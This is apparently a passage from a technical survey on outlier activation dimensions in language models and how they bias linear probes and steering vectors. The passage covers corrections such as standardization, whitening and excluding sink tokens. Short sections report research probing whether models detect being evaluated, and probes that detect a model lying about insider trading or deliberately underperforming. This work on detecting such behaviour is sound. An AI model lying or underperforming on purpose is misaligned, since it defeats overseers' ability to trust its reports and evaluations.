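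The mistake is easy to make because researchers often use one vector for both purposes. One of the methods in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) takes the weights of a logistic-regression probe, scales them to length 1 and steers with them. A probe fitted to raw activations needs no conversion. If the probe was fitted to standardized activations, dividing its weights by $\sigma$ gives the direction that raises the score fastest for a given distance in raw coordinates, while multiplying them by $\sigma$ gives the direction that raises it fastest for a given distance in standardized coordinates. The two directions can be nearly orthogonal, so a paper should state which it uses.

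The same rule extends to any invertible linear correction $z = A(x-\mu)$. Probe weights become $A^\top w_z$, and added vectors become $A^{-1}v_z$. All-but-the-top has no inverse, because nothing in the corrected data shows how far to move along the removed components. For whitening, the formula with $\Sigma^{-1}$ is right for differences between activations, such as a difference in means. For the raw weights of two probes, $w$ and $w'$, the whitened cosine is instead

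$$\frac{w^\top\Sigma\,w'}{\sqrt{(w^\top\Sigma\,w)(w'^\top\Sigma\,w')}}$$

which is simply the correlation between their scores over the data.

Directions from two models also need a common scale. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares a base model with its successors after dividing all their activations by the base model's standard deviations. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.025. Without scaling, the cosines for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the part of the data used, because a few large coordinates dominated them.

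### Choosing a correction and checking the result

The table summarizes what each correction does to the different kinds of extreme value.

| Correction | Massive activation at a few tokens | Nearly constant residual sink | Coordinate that varies widely at most tokens | High-variance direction across many coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sink tokens | Removes it | No effect | No effect | Helps only if those tokens cause it |
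| Subtracting the mean | Little effect | Removes it | Leaves the variation | Leaves the variation |
| Standardizing | Shrinks it, but also the coordinate's ordinary values | Removes the offset | Reduces it to equal weight | Little effect |
| Clipping | Shrinks it, if the cap is low enough | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Deleting or fixing coordinates | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it and its information | No effect |
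| Removing top components | Removes it, if the sample includes those tokens | Removes it by centering | Removes it and its information | Removes it and its information |
| Whitening | Equalizes the variance but leaves the spikes | Removes the offset | Reduces it to equal weight | Reduces it to equal weight |
| Rank correlation | Limits its influence | Limits its influence | Limits its influence | Little effect |

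For most purposes, leaving out the sink tokens and then standardizing is enough. If one principal component still dominates the standardized data, the next step is to remove that component, or to whiten if there are many more samples than coordinates.

Whichever correction is chosen, the analysis is worth running on both the raw and the corrected activations, with both results reported. A third run should delete the $k$ rogue dimensions, and a fourth should delete $k$ coordinates drawn at random from the others. Repeating the fourth run with about 100 different draws shows how much the result changes when $k$ non-rogue coordinates are deleted. In the earlier example based on XLNet, deleting the coordinate that equals 180 lowers the average cosine from 0.986 to about zero, while deleting any other single coordinate leaves it at 0.986. For a direction that runs across many coordinates, the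 equivalent control is to project out random directions.

Adler and colleagues used a control of this kind when studying a feed-forward block in Llama-3.2-3B that amplified their prediction errors. The 25 most important of the block's 8,192 internal units accounted for 94.7% of the nonlinear part of the amplification, while 25 random units accounted for 0.1%. Without the random comparison, a reader could not tell whether the effect was concentrated in a few units or whether any 25 would have produced it.

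Deleting the rogue dimensions may change a result substantially, either because the result was an artifact of their size or because they contain the property under study. Standardization helps distinguish these cases because it keeps the coordinates but removes their extra weight. If the result holds after standardization but not after deletion, it probably depends on real information in the rogue dimensions. If it disappears in both cases, it probably depended on their size.

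## Probes: what goes wrong and how to train and read them

A rogue dimension can ruin one probe and leave another trained on the same activations unharmed, depending on how each fitting method treats differences in scale between coordinates. Most earlier work trained probes on raw activations, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), so many published probes were fitted without first correcting for those differences.

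### Which probes depend on scale

Logistic regression without a weight penalty can, in principle, undo any rescaling. If you divide a coordinate by 100, the fit can multiply its weight by 100, and every score stays the same. For the same reason, standardizing the activations cannot change whether a linear probe can separate two classes perfectly.

This argument assumes that only one set of weights fits the training data best. With $d$ coordinates and at most $d+1$ examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, and infinitely many weight vectors do so. Probe datasets are often this small. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses 450 prompts for streams with 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. When the classes are separable, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, which is the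 shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The scale of the coordinates affects which vector is shortest.

Most probes also have an L2 penalty, which adds $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. Let $s_j$ be the standard deviation of coordinate $j$, and let $v_j = w_j s_j$ be the change in the score when that coordinate moves by one standard deviation. The penalty is then

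$$\tau\sum_j w_j^2 = \tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{s_j^2}$$

For the same effect on the score, the penalty on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 is 1/10,000 of the penalty on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for principal components, with each component's variance in the denominator. It also shows that the max-margin solution is biased toward high-variance components even when the penalty is zero.

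Ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, shrinks the effects of coordinates with small standard deviations the most. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and the loss is an average over examples, each effect $v_j$ keeps a fraction $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\tau)$ of its unpenalized value, where $s_j$ is the coordinate's standard deviation and $\tau$ is the penalty strength. With $\tau = 1$, the effect keeps 99.99% of its value for a standard deviation of 100, 50% for 1, and 1% for 0.1.

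A large coordinate does the most damage when it matches the labels in the training data. Suppose one coordinate is +100 for prompts in a benchmark format and −100 for chat messages, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the property of interest. If the two always have the same sign in the training set, the max-margin weights are proportional to (100, 1), and the format coordinate supplies 99.99% of every score. Standardization reduces its share to half, which is an improvement, but the probe still depends on the format.

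Gradient descent is also slow when the coordinates' scales differ widely. With variances of 10,000 and 1 and a squared-error loss, the step size has to be around 1/10,000 to keep the large coordinate's weight stable. The error in the small coordinate's weight then shrinks by 0.01% per step, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. If training stops early, the probe relies mainly on the large coordinate. Adam reduces this problem by adapting the step size for each weight.

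| Probe | What a large standard deviation $s$ does |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression or least squares, no penalty, many more examples than coordinates | Nothing in principle, but it slows gradient training |
| The same, with fewer examples than coordinates | Makes the coordinate cheap to use |
| L2 penalty | Cuts the cost of a given effect to $1/s^2$ |
| L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | Cuts the cost of a given effect to $1/s$ |
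| Difference in means | Multiplies the sampling error by $s$ |
| First principal component used as the probe | Can make the coordinate the whole probe |

Even extreme coordinates may do little harm when there is plenty of data and the penalty is weak. Li and Subramani trained ridge probes to identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one principal component holds at least 90% of the variance, their probes were 95.9% accurate, compared with 97.4% in Llama-3-8B. They applied their penalty of 0.01 to sums over the whole training set, so with 40,000 training words, even a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have kept more than 99% of its effect.

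### A difference in means with one rogue coordinate

The difference in means is more vulnerable because it ignores variance. Suppose a training set has 200 examples per class. A rogue coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the same true mean in both classes, while an informative coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and class means that are 2 apart.

As in the earlier example with 50 examples on each side, chance alone leaves a gap in the rogue coordinate. With $n$ examples per class and a standard deviation of $s$, its typical size is

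$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 100\sqrt{\frac{2}{200}} = 10$$

A typical difference in means is therefore about (10, 2). The rogue coordinate accounts for 100/104, or 96%, of this vector's squared length, although it carries no information about the class.

To classify a new example, the probe takes the dot product with (10, 2). The average scores of the two classes differ by only 2 × 2 = 4, because only the informative coordinate differs between them. Within each class, the scores have a standard deviation of about 10 × 100 = 1,000. With Gaussian coordinates and a threshold halfway between the classes, the accuracy is

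$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{2\times 1000}\right) \approx 50.1\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

Standardization divides the rogue coordinate by 100 and the informative one by 1.41, its standard deviation over both classes together. The difference in means becomes about (0.1, 1.41). The classes' average scores are then 2 apart, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of about 1. Accuracy therefore rises to $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, which is the best the informative coordinate alone could achieve.

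Collecting more data is not a practical substitute. With 20,000 raw examples per class, the typical sampling error is still 1 and accuracy is 50.8%. Reaching 80% would take about 120 million examples per class.

Logistic regression or least squares would do well on the same raw data, because both account for variance. When the coordinates are uncorrelated and there are many more examples than coordinates, least squares divides each entry of the difference in means by roughly that coordinate's variance. The result is proportional to about (0.001, 2) and again gives 84%. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that, for two equally large classes, the least-squares probe and the difference in means point in the same direction once the data are whitened.

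### Position, punctuation and format

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Many rogue dimensions respond to a token's position or to punctuation, and position and punctuation often differ between the two classes in a probe's training set. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the massive activation at the first period should fall on the last token of a one-sentence prompt but in the middle of a two-sentence prompt. If one class has mostly one-sentence prompts and the other does not, a probe on the last token could separate the classes by the number of sentences.

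*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that prompt format can strongly affect a probe even when activations are standardized. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests and took their success as evidence that models represent whether they are being tested. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt, with 1,076 prompts per class. To rule out length as a cue, she sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and sampled the same number of user requests from each bin.

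At layer 24, the probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluations and none of the user requests. When a language model rewrote the user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten versions as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark.

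Devbunova then trained a second probe on data with both formats in each class, which reduced this error from 94.5% to 7.2%. That probe may have learned the intended distinction, or it may have learned to recognize the four datasets, because the training and test prompts came from the same four. The experiment shows that standardizing and matching lengths are not enough to prevent a format leak. It does not establish that rogue dimensions caused the leak, because Devbunova did not examine individual coordinates.

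Another format leak occurs with contrast pairs, in which the researcher adds "Yes" to one copy of a question and "No" to the other. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that most of the difference between the two activations probably comes from the added word. The usual remedy is to subtract each group's mean activation from the activations in that group. This is safe because the groups depend on the added word and not on which answer is correct, but it removes only a constant difference. Some methods then use the first principal component of the remaining differences as the probe, and a high-variance coordinate can still dominate that component.

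### Prompt length in averaged activations

Researchers often average the activations over all tokens of a prompt before training a probe. If a coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token and varies around zero at the others, its average over $T$ tokens is about

$$\frac{1000}{T}$$

The coordinate then encodes prompt length. It is 50 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 47.6 for one of 21. If the other tokens have a standard deviation of 1, they add noise of only about 0.22, so the coordinate can distinguish prompts that differ by a single token. The probe can therefore use any difference in length between the classes.

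Standardizing this coordinate reduces its weight but doesn't remove the information about length. Excluding the first token and any other token with a massive activation from the average removes this source of length information.

Averaging over only the last few tokens usually avoids the problem too, but short prompts can reintroduce it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* averages the last eight tokens of each prompt and adds no beginning-of-sequence token. One of its example prompts, "How can I kill a Python process?", has seven words and a question mark, so it is probably eight tokens long. Its average would then include the first token, which is left out for longer prompts. A few such short prompts could help explain why the raw cosines in Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied so much between parts of the data. Length probably did not inflate the probes'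 accuracy, because character count alone predicted the label at close to chance.

The opposite case, in which every training prompt has more than eight tokens, is more dangerous. The first token never enters the average, so the coordinate in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.35. A six-token prompt would later produce a value of 1,000/6, or about 167, which is about 470 standard deviations. Even a weight of 0.02 would shift the probe's score by more than 9, enough to decide the classification. Excluding sink tokens during both training and use prevents this.

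A probe trained only on the norm of the activation vector is a partial check for leakage of $T$, because a massive activation also makes the norm of the averaged vector depend on $T$. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that norm-only probes were close to chance on all of its concepts, while probes on activations scaled to norm 1 were nearly as accurate as probes on raw activations. Scaling to norm 1 does not by itself remove the leak, because the ratio between the rogue coordinate and the others still depends on $T$.

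### What the weights mean

A weight in a raw probe is the amount the score changes when a coordinate increases by 1. An increase of 1 is tiny for a rogue dimension and large for an ordinary coordinate. If a rogue dimension has a weight of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 100, its typical effect on the score is 2. An ordinary coordinate with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a typical effect of 0.5. Ranking by weight would put the ordinary coordinate first because its weight is 25 times as large, even though the rogue dimension's typical effect on the score is four times as large.

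Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation puts the weights on a common scale, but the results can still be misleading when coordinates are correlated. The two largest massive activations in LLaMA2-7B average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, and their ratio stays almost constant. If a probe gives the first a weight of 0.151 and the second a weight of 0.256, they contribute about 385 and −385 to the score, which nearly cancel. It is safer to sum the contributions of all the rogue dimensions for each example and take the standard deviation of those sums across examples.

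Testing whether a probe needs these coordinates requires removing them and training a new probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends doing this before interpreting any ablation result. Setting a coordinate to zero in an existing probe measures how much that probe relied on it, but a new probe may recover the same information from other coordinates.

Raw weights are also a poor basis for comparing two probes. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) compared the ordinary cosine with the whitened (covariance-weighted) cosine described earlier. The whitened cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. They trained probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, then tested each probe on other datasets from the same domain. For every pair, they calculated the similarity between the transferred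 probe and one trained on the new dataset.

They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. The table shows how much of the variation in AUC each similarity measure explains.

| Model and datasets | $R^2$, weighted cosine | $R^2$, ordinary cosine |
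|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), where the first version of this result appeared, suggests an explanation. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimensionality below 100. A probe's weights along directions with almost no variance barely affect its scores, but they count fully in an ordinary cosine similarity.

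Ying and colleagues also derive the near-linear relationship. If the scores in each class are Gaussian and the class averages are $s$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where the second formula holds if the best possible probe separates the classes well. Both curves level off as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The fit is weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.79, if a difference in means replaces the logistic regression probe.

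The weighted cosine helps show which probes do the same thing, but it can't be used to predict transfer in advance because it requires a probe trained on labeled data from the new dataset. Anyone with that data could measure the AUC directly.

### When a rogue dimension contains the label

Some rogue dimensions contain the information a probe is supposed to find. Rudman and colleagues tested whether a single coordinate could replace the full sentence vector in their eight fine-tuned models. The five tasks included judging whether a movie review was positive and whether two questions meant the same thing.

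For each fine-tuned model, they took 500 training sentences, found the coordinate with the highest variance and calculated its mean $\mu$. They then predicted one class if the coordinate exceeded $\mu + \epsilon$ and the other class otherwise. They tried every value of $\epsilon$ from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with both ways of assigning the classes, and kept the rule that was most accurate on the training data. They also fitted such a rule to every coordinate and reported the most accurate one. The table shows accuracy on the validation data, averaged over the five tasks and four random seeds.

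| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% |

In GPT-2, one coordinate was almost as accurate as the full model (91.7% versus 91.8% on the movie reviews). In BERT and RoBERTa, the highest-variance coordinate did much worse, but another coordinate came close to the full model. In most models, the best coordinates were among the top few percent by variance. Deleting every high-variance coordinate from these models could therefore discard much of the signal.

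Fine-tuning probably explains part of this result, because training the network to separate the two classes adds variance to any coordinate that encodes the separation. In BERT, the largest variance rose from 0.10 before fine-tuning to 4.87 afterward. Some of the fine-tuned models' outliers may therefore have become outliers because they encode the label. GPT-2 gives stronger evidence that existing rogue dimensions take on task information, because its three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning.

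The experiment also shows only that one coordinate can be sufficient. Rudman and colleagues did not train a new classifier with the outliers removed, so other coordinates may have held the same information. Their findings may not apply to models that haven't been fine-tuned for the task, which are the ones interpretability researchers usually probe.

### How well probes transfer to new data

The best test of a correction is whether it helps a probe on data from a different source. Few studies directly compare probes with and without a correction on such data. Recent work on language models mostly standardizes the activations for every probe, so it cannot show how probes trained on raw activations would have performed.

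Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe to detect deceptive answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 examples from role-playing scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They averaged the activations over each answer, standardized them with the training means and standard deviations, and used those values to standardize three other datasets as well. The probe's AUC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it had to report on its own insider trading, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a task.

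The information needed to do better was present. A search that used labels from the new data selected 8 to 15 of the first 100 principal components. A probe restricted to those components, and trained only on the role-playing data, scored 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. Probes restricted to the same number of components chosen by variance scored far lower on both datasets.

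The lists of components suggest that the L2 penalty may have contributed to the poor transfer. Ten of the 15 principal components with the most influence on the original probe were among the 12 with the highest variance. Only three of the 35 components selected for transfer across the three datasets were among those 12, about as many as random selection would give. Standardization equalizes the variances of the coordinates but not those of the principal components, so the penalty still favors the highest-variance components. Yoo and Skapars did not vary the penalty or whiten the activations, either of which would have tested this explanation.

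Their selection method needs labels from the new data, so it shows what is possible but is not a practical solution. They also had a language model describe each component from its most extreme examples and rate how likely it was to generalize. Selecting the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

Holstege and colleagues compare raw, standardized and whitened activations, though mostly in image models. In the Waterbirds dataset, the probe must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show each kind against its usual background. The main measure is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the probe does worst. Whitening improved this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over raw activations and by 23.6 over standardized ones, so standardizing raw activations lowered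 it by about 10 points. Their theory explains the benefit of whitening but not the loss from standardizing, because standardizing also reduced the probe's reliance on high-variance directions.

On the one language task, which used a fine-tuned BERT model, the three versions did not differ significantly. The misleading feature in that task was the presence of a negation word, which may not correspond to a high-variance direction. Whitening helps when the misleading feature has more variance than the real one, but researchers usually don't know whether it does.

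The number of whitened components also matters. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted a probe in reverse, predicting an image model's activations from known properties of the image. The share of variance explained was 0.181 before standardization and 0.175 after. With whitening, it was 0.174 for 32 components but only 0.009 for 768, because whitening scales up even directions with very little variance to match the rest.

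A standardized probe can still work after the model changes considerably. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on prompts from the original benchmark.

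Changing the prompts lowered the probes' scores more. On the original benchmark, whose safe prompts contain alarming words by design, the base-model probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's advantage over the text classifier shrank to 0.03.

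### A procedure for training and testing a probe

1. Split the data before calculating anything from it. Keep examples that share a template, topic or source text on the same side of the split, or the test will reward the probe for recognizing them. Set aside at least one test set from a different source.

2. Choose the tokens, and leave out those with massive activations. Apply the same rule whenever the probe is in use, including on prompts shorter than any in the training set.

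3. Calculate the means and standard deviations from the training split only, and apply them unchanged to all other data. If each new dataset gets its own means, a probe can appear to transfer well because the researcher has removed a shift that the probe would face in real use.

4. Choose the penalty by testing a wide range of values on held-out groups from the training split. Do this separately for raw and standardized activations. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 has the same effect as making an L2 penalty 100 times weaker, so a comparison at the same nominal penalty mixes two changes.

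5. Test the probe on classes with the same distribution of prompt lengths, counted in tokens, since the length leak depends on tokens and not characters. Then swap the formats, as Devbunova did, so that each class also appears in the other's usual layout.

6. Compare the probe with simpler classifiers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and a word-count classifier is equally easy to add. That study also used random probes drawn from a Gaussian with the same statistics as the real one. If only the overall mean and standard deviation match, such a control spreads its length over all coordinates and cannot reproduce a probe that lies mostly along one rogue dimension.

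7. Set the decision threshold again for each new kind of data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on the first benchmark caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts on the second.

8. Train the probe again without the rogue dimensions, and then with only the rogue dimensions. Report both results beside the original, along with the usual control that deletes the same number of random coordinates. If the rogue dimensions alone do well on the ordinary test set but fall to chance once length and format match, they were encoding length or format. If they still do well, they probably contain information about the property itself, and deleting them would make the probe worse.

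## Steering vectors: what goes wrong and how to build and scale them

Rogue dimensions can distort a steering vector's direction, its strength, or comparisons with other vectors. Fixing one of these problems often leaves the others. For example, masking a noisy coordinate does not help much if the experimenter then sets the strength from a norm that the same coordinate dominates.

### Sampling noise in the direction

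In the probe example with 200 prompts per class, chance produced a gap of about 10 in the rogue coordinate, while the real difference in the informative coordinate was 2. The resulting vector, (10, 2), was useless as a probe but looks less harmful as a steering vector, because the rogue coordinate already varies by about 100 from token to token, so adding 10 keeps it well within its normal range.

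The problem appears when the experimenter scales the vector, usually by normalizing it to length 1 and multiplying by a chosen strength. At a strength of 21, the rogue coordinate shifts by 20.6 and the informative one by 4.1. Without the noise, the informative coordinate would have shifted by the full 21. An experimenter who sees no effect may raise the strength fivefold, which shifts the rogue coordinate by about 103.

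Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, state when the difference in means, $v$, separates two classes well. It points in the best direction, the Fisher direction $S_W^{-1}v$, if the variation within each class (the matrix $S_W$) is the same in every direction. It stays close to that direction if the largest variance is not too many times the smallest, after adding a small constant to both. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 among coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 makes that ratio 10,000.

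The Fisher direction is not necessarily the better vector to add, however. Its entries are probe weights, which convert between raw and standardized coordinates in the opposite way to an added vector. In real models, it can also point in a very different direction from the difference in means. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) extracted vectors for the same concepts by several methods and measured their cosine with the difference in means. The cosine was 0.856 for logistic regression, 0.287 for the first principal component and 0.241 for linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the Fisher direction. The paper tested whether a fine-tuned model could detect injected vectors, so these figures do not show which method steers best.

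### Standardizing and mapping back changes nothing

Standardization fixed the probe, so it is tempting to compute the steering vector from standardized activations too. The difference in means is then

$$v_z = \bar z_{\text{with}} - \bar z_{\text{without}} = \frac{\bar x_{\text{with}} - \bar x_{\text{without}}}{\sigma} = \frac{v}{\sigma}$$

with the division done coordinate by coordinate. To add the vector to the model, the experimenter has to multiply it by $\sigma$ again:

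$$\sigma \odot v_z = v$$

Whitening, or any other invertible linear correction $A$, returns the original vector $v$, including its noise, when the correction is later undone, because $A^{-1}(Av) = v$. Subtracting a common mean from both groups also leaves the difference between them unchanged.

A correction changes the steering vector only if converting back to the original coordinates does not undo it. Leaving out sink tokens meets this condition because it changes which activations are averaged. Deleting a coordinate or reducing its entry does too. Replacing the mean with a robust average, such as the geometric median, limits the influence of a few extreme examples. The change was modest in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's comparison, where the difference of geometric medians had a cosine of 0.937 with the ordinary difference in means.

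### Dropping noisy coordinates, pairing prompts, adding data

Whether to keep a rogue coordinate depends on how its difference compares with its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. For independent groups of $n_+$ and $n_-$ prompts, the standard error of entry $v_j$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}_j = \sqrt{\frac{s_{j,+}^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_{j,-}^2}{n_-}}$$

where $s_{j,+}$ and $s_{j,-}$ are the coordinate's standard deviations within the two groups. In the example, the rogue entry of 10 has a standard error of 10 and the informative entry of 2 has a standard error of 0.1. A simple rule is to set a rogue entry to zero unless it exceeds three standard errors. A gentler one shrinks it:

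$$v'_j = v_j \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SE}_j^2}{v_j^2}\Big)$$

This sets the rogue entry to 0 and leaves the informative one at 1.995. But about one time in twenty, chance produces a rogue entry of 20, which the formula reduces only to 15. The hard cutoff is therefore safer when one coordinate could dominate the vector.

Either rule works best when applied only to the listed rogue dimensions. Suppose a concept shifts each of 4,096 ordinary coordinates by 0.1, and each estimated shift has a standard error of 0.1. Together these shifts form a vector of length 6.4, which is a substantial signal. But a cutoff of even two standard errors would delete about 84% of the coordinates, because each shift is only as large as its standard error.

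Paired prompts reduce the noise at its source. If both versions of a prompt share their topic, wording and length, a rogue coordinate that responds to those things takes nearly the same value in both. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two versions, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_j = s_j\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. With $s_j = 100$, $n = 200$ and $\rho = 0.99$, it falls from 10 to 1. Getting the same improvement from more data would take 100 times as many unpaired prompts.

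Pairing does not remove systematic differences between the two versions of a prompt. If the version with the property always ends in a period and the other does not, a coordinate that responds to periods will differ in every pair, and adding pairs will only make the estimate of this difference more precise. The coordinate will also pass the test against its standard error, so the experimenter has to remove the punctuation difference from the prompts.

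### Mean-centering

Sometimes there is no natural opposite to subtract. A researcher may have a collection of fantasy stories, for instance, but no "anti-fantasy" stories. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, handle this case by subtracting the average activation over ordinary text. They write each activation from the target dataset as

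$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + \nu_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the behavior, $b$ is an offset common to all of the model's activations, and $\nu_i$ is whatever else is particular to that example. Averaging over many examples cancels the $\nu_i$ and leaves $\alpha f + b$. The average over a sample of training text is roughly $b$, so subtracting it gives a multiple of $f$. A nearly constant residual sink is part of $b$ and disappears with it.

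Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's layer 29 vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the vocabulary tokens that best matched each average. Without centering, the top five were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centering, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

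Centering also improved steering on tasks with right and wrong answers. Each steering vector was built from the average activation over prompts that showed GPT-J-6B examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The vector was then added when the model saw a new input without examples. At layer 15, centering raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two of the six, naming capitals and translating English into French.

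Centering did not help at every layer, and it did not reliably help most at the layers where activations pointed in the most similar directions. This is a reason for caution about the explanation, because if removing $b$ were all that mattered, the gain should roughly follow the size of $b$.

A difference in means needs no separate centering because the subtraction already cancels the offset. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) makes this point about a popular early steering vector, the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". Both activations contain the common center, so the subtraction removes it and also pushes the model away from hate. According to the post, these two effects can be separated, for example by subtracting the average activation over stories of all genres to isolate sports from storytelling. *White-Box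 Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a later method that first subtracts the average activation of neutral prompts and then weights the examples unequally.

Mean-centering can also introduce a rogue entry if the target texts and reference passages differ in length, because a massive activation at the first token raises the average more in a shorter text. In the earlier example with a value of 1,000, target texts of 20 tokens and reference passages of 500 tokens would leave an entry of 48 (1,000/20 − 1,000/500). Leaving the first token out of both averages prevents this.

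### Contrastive covariance subspaces

A difference in means also picks up anything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to filter out such confounds by using the variances of many concepts at once. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), starts from the average activation $\mu_c$ of each concept and the average of those averages, $\mu_G$. The unfiltered direction for the target concept $t$ is

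$$\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$$

For every concept they then compute a scatter matrix, which combines the variation within the concept with its distance from the common center:

$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$$

The next step subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts, $\bar S_{\text{other}}$, from that of the target:

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}}$$

A larger $r$ penalizes the variation of the other concepts more heavily. The $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ span the directions along which the target varies much more than the others. CCS keeps only the part of $\delta_t$ that lies in this subspace. Unlike standardization, this projection changes the vector.

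To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues added a confound to the training data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the prompts into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its prompts from a single topic. They gave the steered text a score from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

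| Vector built from the topic-skewed data | Cosine with the planted topic | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered ($\delta_t$) | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| CCS | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Known topic direction removed | – | 0.583 |

The unfiltered vector had scored 0.565 with the balanced data, so the skew lowered its score by 46%. CCS's score fell by only 12% and came close to that of the version that uses topic labels to remove the topic.

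In the main experiments, CCS beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models (8 to 9 billion parameters) and four kinds of task. On AxBench, it scored 75% to 151% higher than a plain difference in means, but telling the model to include the concept worked better than CCS, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B.

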